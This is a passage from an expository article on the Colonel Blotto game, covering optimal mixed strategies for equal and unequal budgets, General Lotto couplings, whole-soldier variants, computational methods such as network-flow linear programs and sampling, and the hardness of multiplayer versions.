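Thomas applied the method to US presidential elections, treating each state's electoral votes as the value of a battlefield. No side of the polygon can be longer than its two neighbours combined, so the largest states must be placed next to other large ones. In one order that works for the 2008 election, California (55 votes) is between Texas (34) and New York (31). Average spending in each state is proportional to its electoral votes. But in simulated draws, Thomas found that resources per unit of value were less evenly spread than earlier work had suggested,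 and depended more strongly on the values themselves.

### Different strategies with the same marginals

All these methods for divisible forces produce uniform commitments, but they combine them differently. The combination doesn't affect the expected payoff, because the payoff is a sum over battlefields. If one side draws commitments $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and the other sends $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the second side expects to win

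$$\sum_j v_j\,\Pr(X_j<y_j),$$

leaving aside ties, which have probability zero here. Each term involves the distribution of only one commitment. Two strategies with the same marginal distributions therefore do equally well against every reply.

Gross and Wagner used this freedom to build some odd-looking solutions for three equal battlefields. In one, the player draws allocations from a hexagon inside the triangle, with a density that rises steadily from zero at the centre to its maximum at the edge. With 12 units, the corners of the hexagon are the six orders of 0, 4 and 8. Replacing the hexagon with six smaller copies leaves the marginals unchanged but cuts the area in use by a third. A player can repeat this any number of times. After ten rounds, all the allocations come from less than 2% of the original area, in a pattern Gross and Wagner call a snowflake.

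Weinstein, in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, found a solution whose allocations lie along lines instead of filling an area. For example, a player with 12 units can draw $X$ uniformly between 0 and 8 and send $X$ units to the first battlefield. The second gets $X+4$ if $X$ is below 4 and $X-4$ otherwise, and the third gets the remainder. A draw of 1 gives 1, 5 and 6, and a draw of 7 gives 7, 3 and 2. The number of units sent to each battlefield is uniform between 0 and 8, as in the disc construction, but this rule needs only one random number and no geometry.

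This method also extends to five battlefields with 100 units a side. A player sets aside 40 units for two of the battlefields and 60 for the other three. For the pair, the player draws a number between 0 and 40, sends that many units to one battlefield and sends the rest to the other. For the trio, the player uses the rule above with every quantity multiplied by five. Draws of 10 and 26 give 10 and 30 for the pair, then 26, 6 and 28 for the trio. Any number of battlefields above one can be split into pairs and trios, so this solves every game with equal budgets and equal values. Dziubiński also builds larger solutions from smaller ones in the whole-unit game.

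A player can fix the total force sent to each group of equally valued battlefields and randomise only how that total is divided within the group. Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry use this method in *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*. It requires at least three battlefields of each value.

When forces come in whole soldiers, even the marginals can differ between optimal strategies. In the six-soldier game, a player can choose 0-3-3, 1-1-4 or 1-2-3 with equal probability and shuffle the numbers across the battlefields, or can simply shuffle 0-2-4. Both strategies are optimal because no reply to either averages more than zero. Yet the first sends an odd number of soldiers to any given battlefield two times in three, while the second never does.

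The choice of coupling can matter when a side needs a majority. With three equal battlefields and equal budgets it makes no difference, because winning all three would take more force than the opponent has. Ties aside, each side wins one or two, so a higher average number of wins means a higher chance of a majority. With five battlefields, a side can win from one to four, and two strategies with the same average can differ in how often they win at least three.

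### Three players with equal forces

The sphere is also useful with three players. If each has 12 units to divide among three equal battlefields, a player can pick a random point on a sphere of radius 1 and send each battlefield 12 times the square of the corresponding coordinate. The squares add up to 1, so the player always uses exactly 12 units.

A single rival sends less than $t$ units to a given battlefield with probability $\sqrt{t/12}$. A player must beat both rivals to win there, which happens with probability $t/12$, so each unit again adds the same chance of winning on every battlefield. With 12 units, a player wins at most one battlefield on average, a fair share of the three. A player now sends anywhere from nothing to the entire budget to a battlefield, rather than at most two thirds of it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues extend this method to more battlefields and to unequal values,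 as long as no battlefield is worth more than a third of the total.

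## Finding the best play when one side is weaker

A weaker side can't simply reuse the methods that work between equals. Suppose the side with 60 units in the running example plays as it would against an equal opponent, sending each battlefield a random amount spread uniformly between 0 and 24. The side with 100 can send just over 24 units to each of four battlefields, which guarantees winning them, and win the fifth about one time in six with what is left. It wins nearly 4.17 battlefields on average, whereas better play by the weaker side would hold it to 3.5.

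To find that better play, a modeller first solves a much easier game in which each side has to meet its budget only on average, then looks for a coupling that keeps every draw within the budget.

### Budgets that hold on average

In the General Lotto game, a player chooses a probability distribution for each battlefield, and the averages of these distributions must add up to no more than the player's budget. According to Dziubiński, the economist Roger Myerson defined the version with divisible forces in 1993, without giving it that name. Paarporn and Marden say the game is appealing because formulas exist for every combination of budgets and values.

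Under the relaxed budget, the number of units a side randomly draws for one battlefield no longer constrains the number it draws for another. Kovenock and Roberson show that each side then behaves as if it paid a fixed price for every unit. Each battlefield becomes a separate all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins.

In the running example, one more unit would bring the stronger side 0.015 of a battlefield and the weaker side 0.025. Winning a battlefield is therefore worth about 67 units to the stronger side (1/0.015) but only 40 to the weaker. The weaker side never commits more than 40 units to a battlefield, and so the stronger side has no reason to go higher either. In equilibrium:

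- the stronger side's commitment to each battlefield is uniform between 0 and 40;
- the weaker side gives up each battlefield with probability 0.4, and otherwise draws its commitment uniformly from the same range.

The stronger side averages 20 units per battlefield, or 100 in all. The weaker side averages 0.6 × 20 = 12, or 60 in all. It can compete on equal terms for some battlefields by giving up the others completely. The same equilibrium also appears in a model of competing microbes.

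### Proving the payoff bound

Suppose the weaker side abandons this strategy and sends $y_1,\dots,y_5$ instead. Against a uniform draw from 0 to 40, it wins battlefield $i$ with probability at most $y_i/40$. Its expected number of wins is therefore at most

$$\frac{y_1+\dots+y_5}{40}=\frac{60}{40}=1.5.$$

If the stronger side sends $x_i$ to a battlefield, it wins when the weaker side has given up, or when it outbids a uniform draw. Its expected number of wins is at most

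$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(0.4+0.6\,\frac{x_i}{40}\right)=2+0.6\times\frac{100}{40}=3.5.$$

The two bounds add up to five, the number of battlefields, so neither side can improve on its share. In general, if the stronger side has $A$ units and the weaker side has $B$, the weaker side wins $B/(2A)$ of the total value, which is 30% here.

As with equal budgets, only the marginal distributions matter, so the result carries over to the Blotto game if each side can find a coupling that keeps these distributions and always fits its budget.

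### Fitting the budget on every draw

The stronger side already has such a coupling. Its marginals are the same as against an equal opponent with 100 units, so it can reuse the pentagon from the equal-budget game. It doesn't need to know exactly how weak its opponent is, as long as the opponent has at least 40 units.

The weaker side can pick three of the five battlefields at random and play them as it would a game in which both sides have 60 units. In that game, it should commit a random amount to each battlefield, uniformly distributed between 0 and 40, with the three amounts always totaling 60. For example, it might send 10, 30 and 20 units to the chosen battlefields and nothing to the other two. Each battlefield has a two-in-five chance of being left out, which matches the required probability of 0.4.

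This shortcut works because 60% of five is a whole number. With 50 units, the weaker side should contest 2.5 battlefields on average. It can still choose three at random, but one of them must receive nothing half the time. Bichler and Ghosh handle such cases by drawing allocations from a few line segments. For 50 units, their formulas give four:

| Chance of using the segment | One end | Other end |
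|---|---|---|
| 5/24 | 0, 10, 40 | 40, 0, 10 |
| 4/24 | 10, 0, 40 | 0, 40, 10 |
| 12/24 | 40, 10, 0 | 10, 40, 0 |
| 3/24 | 40, 10, 0 | 0, 40, 10 |

The player picks a segment with the stated probability, then picks a point on it uniformly at random. Halfway along the segment in the top row, for example, the commitments are 20, 5 and 25. The commitments total 50 at every point on every segment. Each of the first two commitments is uniformly distributed between 0 and 40. The third is zero half the time and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 40.

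A simple test shows when a coupling of this kind exists. Suppose the commitment to each battlefield is zero with some probability and otherwise uniform between zero and some maximum. Perchet and colleagues adapt a result from probability theory to show that the commitments can be coupled so that they always add up to their average total if and only if no single maximum exceeds that total. The condition is clearly necessary, since a side with 60 units can't send 70 to one battlefield, but surprisingly it is also sufficient.

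In the running example, the weaker side may need to commit as many as 40 units to one battlefield, and it has 60. With $n$ equal battlefields, this maximum is $2A/n$, so the method works whenever the weaker side has at least $2/n$ of the stronger side's force.

### When the gap is too wide

As the weaker side's force shrinks, the General Lotto solution has it contest fewer battlefields, from three on average with 60 units to two with 40. Below 40 it would have to contest fewer than two, and it runs out of ways to vary its commitments while always spending its whole budget. Roberson's 2006 solution therefore divides the game into several ranges. The formulas for the weaker side's share of the battlefields, with $r=B/A$, are

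$$\begin{cases}\dfrac r2 & \text{if } r\ge \dfrac2n\\[2mm] \dfrac2n-\dfrac{2}{n^2r} & \text{if } \dfrac1{n-1}\le r\le\dfrac2n\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } r\le\dfrac1n.\end{cases}$$

A fourth range lies between $1/n$ and $1/(n-1)$. For five battlefields and a stronger side with 100 units, the ranges are:

| Weaker side's force, $B$ | Battlefields it wins on average |
|---|---|
| 40 to 100 units | $B/40$ |
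| 25 to 40 units | $2-40/B$ |
| between 20 and 25 units | 0.2, rising in steps towards 0.4 |
| 20 units or fewer | none |

When the weaker side has 30 units against 100 across five battlefields, the simple formula gives it 15% of the battlefields, or three quarters of one. The correct share is $0.4-0.267=0.133$, or two thirds of one. The simple formula is too high because it assumes that the weaker side can sometimes send 40 units to one battlefield. The stronger side knows that it can't, and doesn't waste force guarding against it.

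With 30 units, the weaker side picks two battlefields at random, draws a number uniformly between 0 and 30 for one of them, and sends the rest to the other. A stronger side that sends $x_i\le 30$ to each battlefield then wins

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(0.6+0.4\,\frac{x_i}{30}\right)=3+\frac43\approx4.33$$

on average, and sending more than 30 anywhere adds nothing.

The stronger side also changes its distribution. It sends exactly 30 units to a given battlefield one time in three, and otherwise draws a number uniformly between 0 and 30. Each unit the weaker side sends to a battlefield then raises its chance of winning there by 1/45, so 30 units give it a two-thirds chance.

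The stronger side can manage this with 100 units. Putting 30 units on every battlefield would take 150, which is 50 more than it has, so it subtracts a random shortfall from each battlefield, with the five shortfalls totaling 50. No shortfall is larger than 30, so the test for a coupling succeeds. The test continues to succeed until the weaker side's force falls below 25. The total shortfall is then smaller than the weaker side's force, so the stronger side can no longer leave a battlefield empty without wasting units elsewhere.

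How ties are scored matters in this range. If the weaker side puts all 30 units on one battlefield, it ties one time in three, and splitting those ties would raise its average from 2/3 to 5/6. The usual models avoid this by awarding such ties to the stronger side. If the rules split ties, the stronger side can still come as close as it likes to 4.33 by playing as if its opponent had slightly more than 30 units.

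The original statement of this part of the theorem contained two errors. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, moved the boundary case $r=2/n$ into the middle range and withdrew the claim that the stronger side's marginal distributions are unique there. The payoffs are still unique, because every equilibrium of a constant-sum game gives the same payoffs.

Between 20 and 25 units, the weaker side's prospects rise in jumps. With 22 units, it can send everything to one battlefield chosen at random. The stronger side would need 110 units to match that on all five, so the weaker side wins at least 0.2 battlefields on average. The stronger side can hold it to that average by sending just over 22 units to each of four battlefields and almost 12 to a randomly chosen fifth. The weaker side can win only at the fifth, and it can't send enough units to two battlefields to improve its chance of finding it, because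 that would take nearly 24.

The same argument gives an average of 0.2 battlefields won for any force from just over 20 to about 22.2 units. Growing from 20 units to 21 therefore raises the weaker side's average from 0 to 0.2, but a 22nd unit adds nothing. With 23 units it wins about 0.27, because it can now threaten two places at once. The average then rises in steps that get closer and closer together, reaching 0.4 at 25 units.

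If the weaker side has 20 units or fewer, the stronger side can match that entire force in every contest, as in the earlier case of 300 units against 60. The stronger side then wins every contest, though at exactly 20 units this requires that it win ties.

### Only two battlefields

With two battlefields, the threshold $2/n$ equals 1, so the simple formula never applies when forces are unequal. Gross and Wagner solved the two-battlefield game in 1950 for any budgets and values, and Bichler and Ghosh credit Macdonell and Mastronardi with describing all its equilibria in 2015.

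With two battlefields, one number describes each side's plan, since the units it doesn't send to one go to the other. Suppose 100 units face 60, and the stronger side leads by $d$ units on the northern battlefield. Its lead in the south is then $40-d$, so it wins both battlefields exactly when $d$ lies between 0 and 40. Otherwise, ties aside, each side wins one. Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu use the same comparison in *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (2017) for a variant in which players must list their forces in non-decreasing order.

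The game therefore resembles hide-and-seek. The weaker side chooses a number between 0 and 60 to send north, and the stronger side tries to catch it in an interval 40 units wide. The weaker side can toss a coin between 60-0 and 0-60, since no such interval contains both 0 and 60. The stronger side can toss a coin between 65-35 and 35-65, since at least one of these wins both battlefields whatever the weaker side does. On average, the stronger side wins 1.5 battlefields and the weaker side 0.5.

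If the stronger side has only 85 units, its interval shrinks to 25. The weaker side can now choose among 60-0, 30-30 and 0-60 with equal chances, and the stronger side will win both battlefields at most one time in three. The stronger side then wins 4/3 battlefields on average, which it can guarantee by choosing among 65-20, 42.5-42.5 and 20-65 with equal chances.

Now suppose the north is worth 2 points, the south is worth 1, and 100 units again face 60. The weaker side should attack the north only one time in three. The stronger side guards the north two times in three, which makes the south a better target than its value suggests. Attacking either battlefield earns the weaker side an average of 2/3 of a point.

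### Battlefields worth different amounts

With three or more battlefields, the General Lotto solution extends to unequal values when both sides agree on them. If battlefield $i$ is worth a share $v_i$ of the total, the stronger side draws its commitment uniformly between 0 and $2Av_i$. The weaker side gives up each battlefield with probability $1-B/A$ and otherwise draws uniformly from the same range. It still wins $B/(2A)$ of the total value on average, however the value is distributed.

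Perchet and colleagues applied their coupling test to these distributions. Both sides can fit them to their budgets if and only if

$$\max_i v_i\le\frac{B}{2A},$$

which means that no battlefield may be worth more than half the ratio of the weaker side's budget to the stronger side's. With 60 units against 100, the limit is 30% of the total value.

Five battlefields worth 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 points only just meet this condition. The stronger side commits up to 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 units to them, and the weaker side wins 30 of the 100 points on average. If the most valuable battlefield were worth 31 points and the next one 24, the weaker side would sometimes have to send more than 60 units to one place. An earlier method by Schwartz and colleagues needs at least four battlefields of each value at this ratio of budgets, so it can't solve a game in which all five differ.

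The weaker side must contest each battlefield 60% of the time, yet it can't decide separately for each one, because its plans would not always fit the budget. Bichler and Ghosh settle these decisions in pairs. Take the battlefields worth 30 and 25 points:

- With probability 5/11, the side decides to contest the 30-point battlefield for certain and gives the other a 12% chance.
- With probability 6/11, it decides to contest the 25-point battlefield for certain and gives the other a chance of about 27%.

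Either way, the player's expected spending on the pair stays the same, and each battlefield still has a 60% chance overall. The player repeats this with another pair until at most one battlefield remains undecided. It then combines the battlefields it will certainly contest into at most three groups, as in the equal-budget game, and draws the group totals together. Perchet and colleagues approximated that last step by computer, while Bichler and Ghosh give exact formulas that can be computed in time proportional to the number of battlefields.

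If one battlefield is too valuable, an equilibrium may still exist, but it must use other marginal distributions. Bichler and Ghosh can approximate it for any budgets and any battlefield values, as long as both sides agree on the values. Earlier work had relied on general existence theorems whose conditions can fail in this game. Bichler and Ghosh fill that gap by proving directly that the most one side can guarantee itself equals the least the other can hold it to, or comes as close as either side likes.

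### When the players disagree about values

Suppose there are two harbours and two hills. Red values each harbour at 4 points and each hill at 1, while Blue values each hill at 4 and each harbour at 1. Both have 100 units. Kovenock and Roberson solved the General Lotto game for disagreements of this kind, and found that one game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Their method gives three here:

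| Equilibrium | Red's average points | Blue's average points |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Favourable to Blue | 5.48 | 8.27 |
| Favourable to Red | 8.27 | 5.48 |

In the balanced equilibrium, each side sends a random amount, drawn uniformly between 0 and 80 units, to each place it values highly. It gives up each of the other places with probability 3/4.

In the equilibrium that favours Blue, Blue uses an average of 63 units to attack harbours that it hardly values. Red responds by defending them with about 96.5 units and almost ignores the hills. Blue can then hold the hills with its remaining 37 units, which leaves it enough force to attack the harbours. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The third equilibrium is the same with the roles reversed.

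All three are also equilibria of the Blotto game, because no distribution puts more than 100 units in one place. Kovenock and Roberson show that multiple equilibria persist over whole ranges of budgets and values. A modeller who knows both sides' budgets and values may therefore still be unable to predict who does better. An equilibrium strategy also no longer protects a side as it does in a constant-sum game, because the other side may be playing its part in a different equilibrium.

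Disagreement can also prevent a coupling when budgets are equal. With one harbour and one hill instead of two of each, the balanced General Lotto equilibrium would require sides with only 100 units to commit up to 160.

*Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) notes that Kovenock and Roberson's sufficient condition for moving from General Lotto to Blotto covers only a limited range of games. Perchet and colleagues later gave an exact test for each General Lotto equilibrium of this type, along with a simpler sufficient condition that gets stricter as the players' values move further apart. No general solution exists for games that fail the test. Bichler and Ghosh's approximation method doesn't cover them, because it requires both sides to agree on the values.

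### Whole soldiers

Hart studied the game with whole soldiers using two related games. In the Colonel Lotto game, each side chooses a list of numbers and chance decides which numbers meet, as in the equal-forces case. This game has the same value as the Blotto game. In the General Lotto game for whole soldiers, each side chooses a probability distribution over whole numbers with the right average. If both sides can build optimal distributions from lists that use exactly the soldiers they have, those lists also solve the Blotto game.

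If 15 soldiers face 9 on five battlefields, the same ratio as 100 against 60, the stronger side averages 3 soldiers per battlefield. By Hart's theorem, it should send 1, 3 or 5 to each with equal probability. In general, if the stronger side's average is a whole number $m$, it uses the odd numbers from 1 to $2m-1$. It always sends at least one soldier because the weaker side leaves some battlefields empty, and one soldier is enough to win a battlefield that would otherwise be tied.

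If an opponent sends $y$ soldiers to a battlefield, they meet 1, 3 or 5 soldiers, and the opponent's chance of winning minus its chance of losing is $y/3-1$ for $y$ up to six. With nine soldiers across five battlefields, the opponent's total is therefore at most $9/3-5=-2$, which corresponds to 1.5 wins and 3.5 losses.

To use exactly 15 soldiers, the stronger side can shuffle 1, 3 and 5 over three battlefields and send 1-5, 3-3 or 5-1, with equal probability, to the other two. The weaker side picks three battlefields at random and shuffles 1, 3 and 5 over them. When it contests a battlefield, it may also draw from the even numbers from 0 to $2m$, here 0, 2, 4 and 6. But it can't use only even numbers, because they can't add up to its 9 soldiers.

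It matters whether the numbers of soldiers and battlefields are odd or even. With 100 soldiers on five battlefields, the stronger side would need to place an odd number of soldiers from 1 to 39 on each, but five odd numbers can't add up to 100. Dziubiński extended Hart's results to many cases with unequal forces in 2025. But when the stronger side can divide its soldiers equally among the battlefields, his theorem requires the numbers of soldiers and battlefields to be both odd or both even.

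The theorem therefore doesn't cover the running example with whole soldiers, but the same work narrows the answer to a small range. The weaker side can hold its opponent to 3.5 battlefields by using even numbers of soldiers, which can add up to 60. The stronger side can guarantee itself about 3.484 by playing the optimal strategy for 99 soldiers and adding the last one anywhere.

Dziubiński also solved many games in which the stronger side can't divide its soldiers equally. Even numbers then suit the weaker side best, but a side with an odd total has to send an odd number somewhere. His formulas give these results for 11 soldiers on five battlefields:

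| Weaker side's soldiers | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's wins, whole soldiers | 3.90 | 3.60 | 3.43 |
| Stronger side's wins, divisible forces | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.41 |

The weaker side does slightly better with 6 soldiers than it would if forces were divisible, and slightly worse with 5 or 7. A sixth soldier gains it 0.30 battlefields, but a seventh gains it only 0.17.

With 2 soldiers against 11, the weaker side can earn something from ties. If the stronger side sends at least 2 soldiers to every battlefield, it can send 3 to only one. The weaker side can then send both its soldiers to a random battlefield and tie there with a four in five chance, which earns it 0.4 battlefields on average. If forces could be split into fractions of a soldier, the weaker side would earn nothing.

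The largest remaining gap is where the weaker side has more soldiers than the stronger side's average per battlefield (rounded down) but fewer than about twice that average. When the stronger side has 11 soldiers and there are five battlefields, the only unsolved case is a weaker side with 3 soldiers. A computer can solve that game directly, since the stronger side has only 1,365 possible allocations and the weaker side has 35.

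## Computing strategies for large games

A computer can solve a game with 1,365 allocations by listing them all, but the list soon becomes too long. To count the ways of placing $n$ soldiers on $k$ battlefields, line up the soldiers and insert $k-1$ dividers. The number of arrangements is

$$\binom{n+k-1}{k-1}.$$

A player with 100 soldiers and ten battlefields has 4,263,421,511,271 possible allocations. Storing one probability for each would take about 34 terabytes. If both sides had 100 soldiers, a table of every pair of allocations would have about $1.8\times10^{25}$ entries.

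### Tracking each battlefield separately

Expected payoffs depend only on the marginal distributions, so a computer can work without the list. For 100 soldiers on ten battlefields, it needs 1,010 probabilities, one for each number of soldiers from 0 to 100 on each battlefield. *From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) used this fact to give the first polynomial-time method for whole soldiers. The method's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of soldiers and battlefields. It handles any budgets and battlefield values, as long as one side's gain is the other's loss.

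Some tables of probabilities don't correspond to any strategy. Suppose a side has two soldiers, and its table assigns 0 or 2 to one battlefield with equal probability and always assigns 1 to the other. The total averages two soldiers, but every draw uses either one or three.

A table is therefore a valid solution only if some real strategy produces it and no opposing allocation does too well against that strategy. Ahmadinejad and colleagues reduce checking both conditions to the simpler task of finding the allocation with the highest total score, given a score for each number of soldiers on each battlefield.

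Dynamic programming does this by adding one battlefield at a time. Suppose an opponent with 4 soldiers on three battlefields plays 2-2-0 or 0-1-3 with equal chances, and ties split the value. The average winnings from each commitment are:

| Soldiers sent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First battlefield | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Second battlefield | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
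| Third battlefield | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

On the first two battlefields, the best totals for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 soldiers are 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. When the third battlefield is included, sending nobody there gives 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, sending one soldier gives 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, and sending more gives less. A best reply, such as 2-2-0, therefore wins 1.75 battlefields on average, compared with 1.5 in an even game.

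In general, if $W_k(s)$ is the average payoff from sending $s$ soldiers to battlefield $k$, the best total from the first $k$ battlefields with $t$ soldiers is

$$D_k(t)=\max_{0\le s\le t}\big[D_{k-1}(t-s)+W_k(s)\big].$$

For 100 soldiers on ten battlefields, this takes about 50,000 additions instead of a search through four trillion allocations.

Ahmadinejad and colleagues find an equilibrium by combining this calculation with the ellipsoid method, which tries one table after another and uses each failed test to narrow the search. The method is far too slow to use. In *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016) put its running time at the order of $N^{12}K^4$ for $N$ soldiers and $K$ battlefields. In *Sampling Equilibria*, Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) put it at $N^{13}K^{14}$. With 100 soldiers and ten battlefields,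 even the lower figure is $10^{28}$ steps, which would take about 300 years at a billion billion steps per second.

### Strategies as flows through a network

Behnezhad and colleagues found a much smaller description of the same problem. They draw a network in which each point records how many battlefields a side has dealt with and how many soldiers it has used. An arrow from 30 soldiers used to 45 means that the next battlefield receives 15. The routes from the start to the point where the side has used all its soldiers match the possible allocations one to one.

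A mixed strategy corresponds to one unit of flow through this network, with each route carrying the probability of its allocation. Checking a flow only requires confirming that the amount entering each intermediate point equals the amount leaving it. Any flow that passes can be split into at most as many routes as the network has arrows. There may be several ways to split it, but they all give the same marginal distributions and therefore the same expected payoff.

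The equilibrium problem then becomes a linear program, in which a standard solver finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. One set of constraints describes the flow. The other contains the dynamic program for the opponent's best reply, written as

$$D_k(t)\ge D_{k-1}(t-s)+W_k(s)\quad\text{for every } s,$$

and the solver makes the opponent's final total as small as it can.

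For 100 soldiers on ten battlefields, the network has 51,510 arrows. In general, the program has on the order of $N^2K$ variables and constraints, and Behnezhad and colleagues prove that any linear program for the general problem needs at least that many constraints, up to a constant factor. On a dual-core computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, their program solved a game of 20 soldiers against 20 on ten battlefields in under four seconds. A game of 30 against 30 on twenty battlefields took more than nine minutes, but 25 against 30 took 52 seconds. The payoffs were close to those in Roberson's solution for divisible forces, especially when there were many soldiers per battlefield.

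The network also extends to several kinds of resource, such as money and staff, but it grows quickly. With ten battlefields and 100 units of each of two resources, it would have about 265 million arrows.

Adding costs takes much less extra computation. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2025) considers players who pay for the units they use and can keep the rest. Adding each side's costs to its opponent's payoff makes the game zero-sum. This doesn't change either side's best replies, because neither side controls the other's costs. One extra battlefield then accounts for the units each side holds back, and the flow program solves the resulting game.

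### Learning an equilibrium by sampling

Beaglehole and colleagues instead let a computer play both sides for many rounds. In every round, each side draws an allocation at random, giving less weight to allocations that would have done badly so far. The weight is $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the allocation's total past loss and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side's record of draws, treated as a mixed strategy, gets close to an equilibrium with high probability. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of allocations. For the four trillion allocations above, that logarithm is only about 29.

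Each draw must still avoid the list. Because losses add up across battlefields, an allocation's weight is a product with one factor per battlefield. The sum of all the weights therefore obeys a recursion like the one for the best reply:

$$f_k(t)=\sum_{s=0}^{t}\beta^{\ell_k(s)}f_{k-1}(t-s),$$

where $\ell_k(s)$ is the past loss from sending $s$ soldiers to battlefield $k$. The computer uses these sums to draw the battlefields one at a time. Before the first round every weight is 1, so $f_{10}(100)$ is just the number of allocations. Of these, 9 in 109 leave any given battlefield empty, so the computer leaves it empty with that probability.

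With very large armies, the program can replace the sums with approximations that have only a few steps. For a fixed total value at stake, the running time is on the order of $K^4(\log N)^4/\varepsilon^6$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that either side could gain by switching strategies. Doubling the army hardly changes the running time, but halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 64. When $N$ is at most around $K^2$, a simpler version runs in time on the order of $NK^2/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ only quadruples the running time.

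### Exact draws with divisible forces

When forces are divisible and the General Lotto marginals can be coupled, the computer only has to draw from the coupling. Grouping battlefields, as described earlier, leaves at most four quantities to couple: up to three groups and one battlefield that the side may still give up. Perchet and colleagues devised this reduction and approximated the coupling on a grid. Their method takes on the order of $n^2+\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps in total for $n$ battlefields and an error of $\varepsilon$. With an error of 1%, the second term alone is several hundred million.

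The exact formulas that Bichler and Ghosh published in November 2026 use line segments to couple three quantities, as in the earlier example of 50 units against 100. A fourth quantity requires another step. Suppose a side has 60 units. Three groups receive uniformly distributed amounts of up to 35, 35 and 40 units, and a single battlefield receives nothing half the time and a uniformly distributed amount of up to 20 units otherwise. The averages add up to 60, and the four amounts in each draw must also add up to 60.

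The solution uses a temporary quantity $Z$, uniform between 0 and 30:

1. Couple the first two groups with $Z$ so that the three always total 50.
2. Couple the third group and the single battlefield with $30-Z$ so that these three always total 40.
3. Discard the temporary quantities, which together always total 30. This leaves 50 + 40 − 30 = 60.

This splitting is impossible for some distributions. In those cases, the method's first step is to decide whether to contest the single battlefield, and it adjusts the other three distributions to compensate.

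Setting up the strategies and making each draw both take time proportional to $n$. No method can draw faster, since writing down an allocation takes $n$ steps. If the players disagree about values, checking whether the method applies takes slightly longer, on the order of $n\log n$. These figures assume a computer that handles real numbers exactly. A version for ordinary computers has a small error, whose size the user can choose, but every draw still uses exactly the full budget when the players agree on values.

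### Why a fine grid can fail

If no coupling of the General Lotto marginals exists, one alternative is to divide each budget into many small units and solve the game in which players allocate only whole units. Bichler and Ghosh show that this can fail however small the units are.

Their example has two equally valued battlefields and budgets in the ratio 3 to 2. Suppose the stronger side has 60 units and the weaker side has 40. With whole units, these strategies form an exact equilibrium:

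| Side | Allocations and probabilities |
|---|---|
| Stronger | 19-41 (1/3), 21-39 (1/6), 40-20 (1/3), 41-19 (1/6) |
| Weaker | 0-40, 20-20, 40-0 (1/3 each) |

The weaker side wins one third of the total value on average, and no reply in whole units does better. But if it can split a unit, it can send 19.5 and 20.5. It then wins one battlefield against every plan except 21-39, which raises its average by 1/12, to 5/12 of the total value.

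Ties cause the problem. The weaker side wants to beat 19 on the first battlefield and 20 on the second. This takes just over 39 units if forces are divisible, but whole units require 20 + 21 = 41, one more than the side has. If the units are half as large, 19 becomes 19.5 and 21 becomes 20.5 in the corresponding equilibrium. The weaker side can then gain 1/12 again by sending 19.75 and 20.25.

The grid still gives the correct value of the game. It also contains a sound strategy for the stronger side, which is to choose 15-45, 30-30 or 45-15 with equal probability. No reply to that strategy, in whole units or otherwise, wins more than one third. But a solver may return either strategy, since both are optimal on the grid. Bichler and Ghosh say that choosing carefully among the grid's equilibria might work, though this would need its own proof.

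### Approximating any two-player game with agreed values

Bichler and Ghosh's approximation scheme solves the problem with ties by not restricting replies to a grid. Suppose a strategy uses only a finite list of commitments on each battlefield. A reply then only needs to match a listed commitment or go just above it on each battlefield. A combination of these choices is feasible if the listed amounts total no more than the opponent's budget, or strictly less if the opponent has to exceed any of them. In the grid example, 19 + 20 is less than 40, so the reply that the grid missed passes this test.

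A finite list is enough because a player can round its commitments down with little loss. The proof rounds each commitment down to a nearby percentile of the distribution for that battlefield, even if that is many units lower. Every allocation still fits the budget, and the chance of winning any battlefield changes only slightly. The algorithm then combines a learning method like that of Beaglehole and colleagues with dynamic programming, which selects allocations that fit the budget.

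The running time is on the order of

$$n+\frac{m^2}{\varepsilon^5},\qquad m=\min\{n,1/\varepsilon\},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is now a share of the total value. The algorithm merges battlefields of small value, so beyond $1/\varepsilon$ battlefields each extra one adds little work. Accuracy is expensive. With five battlefields and an error of 1%, the second term is 250 billion, and halving the error multiplies it by 32. In ordinary binary arithmetic, that term becomes $m^3/\varepsilon^6$. Bichler and Ghosh used ChatGPT to help improve the running times.

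The result settles whether an efficient method exists for these games, but the exact method is much faster whenever it applies.

### More than two players

The linear program works because one side's gain is the other's loss, but that condition is no longer enough when a third player joins. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 show that this is an obstacle by proving that several versions of the game are PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. An efficient method for any PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in the class, including finding an equilibrium of any two-player game from its payoff table.

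The September paper, *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, proves hardness when players value battlefields differently and split ties equally, even if each player has only three soldiers. A player with three soldiers has few enough possible allocations to list, so the number of allocations can't be the cause of the hardness.

The proof builds a logic circuit out of players. Each main player has two important battlefields and sends two soldiers to one and one soldier to the other. The battlefield that gets two soldiers determines whether the player represents a 0 or a 1. Players with one or two soldiers react to that choice and compete for the next main player's battlefields, which pushes that player towards the value the circuit requires. An equilibrium of the game therefore solves the circuit.

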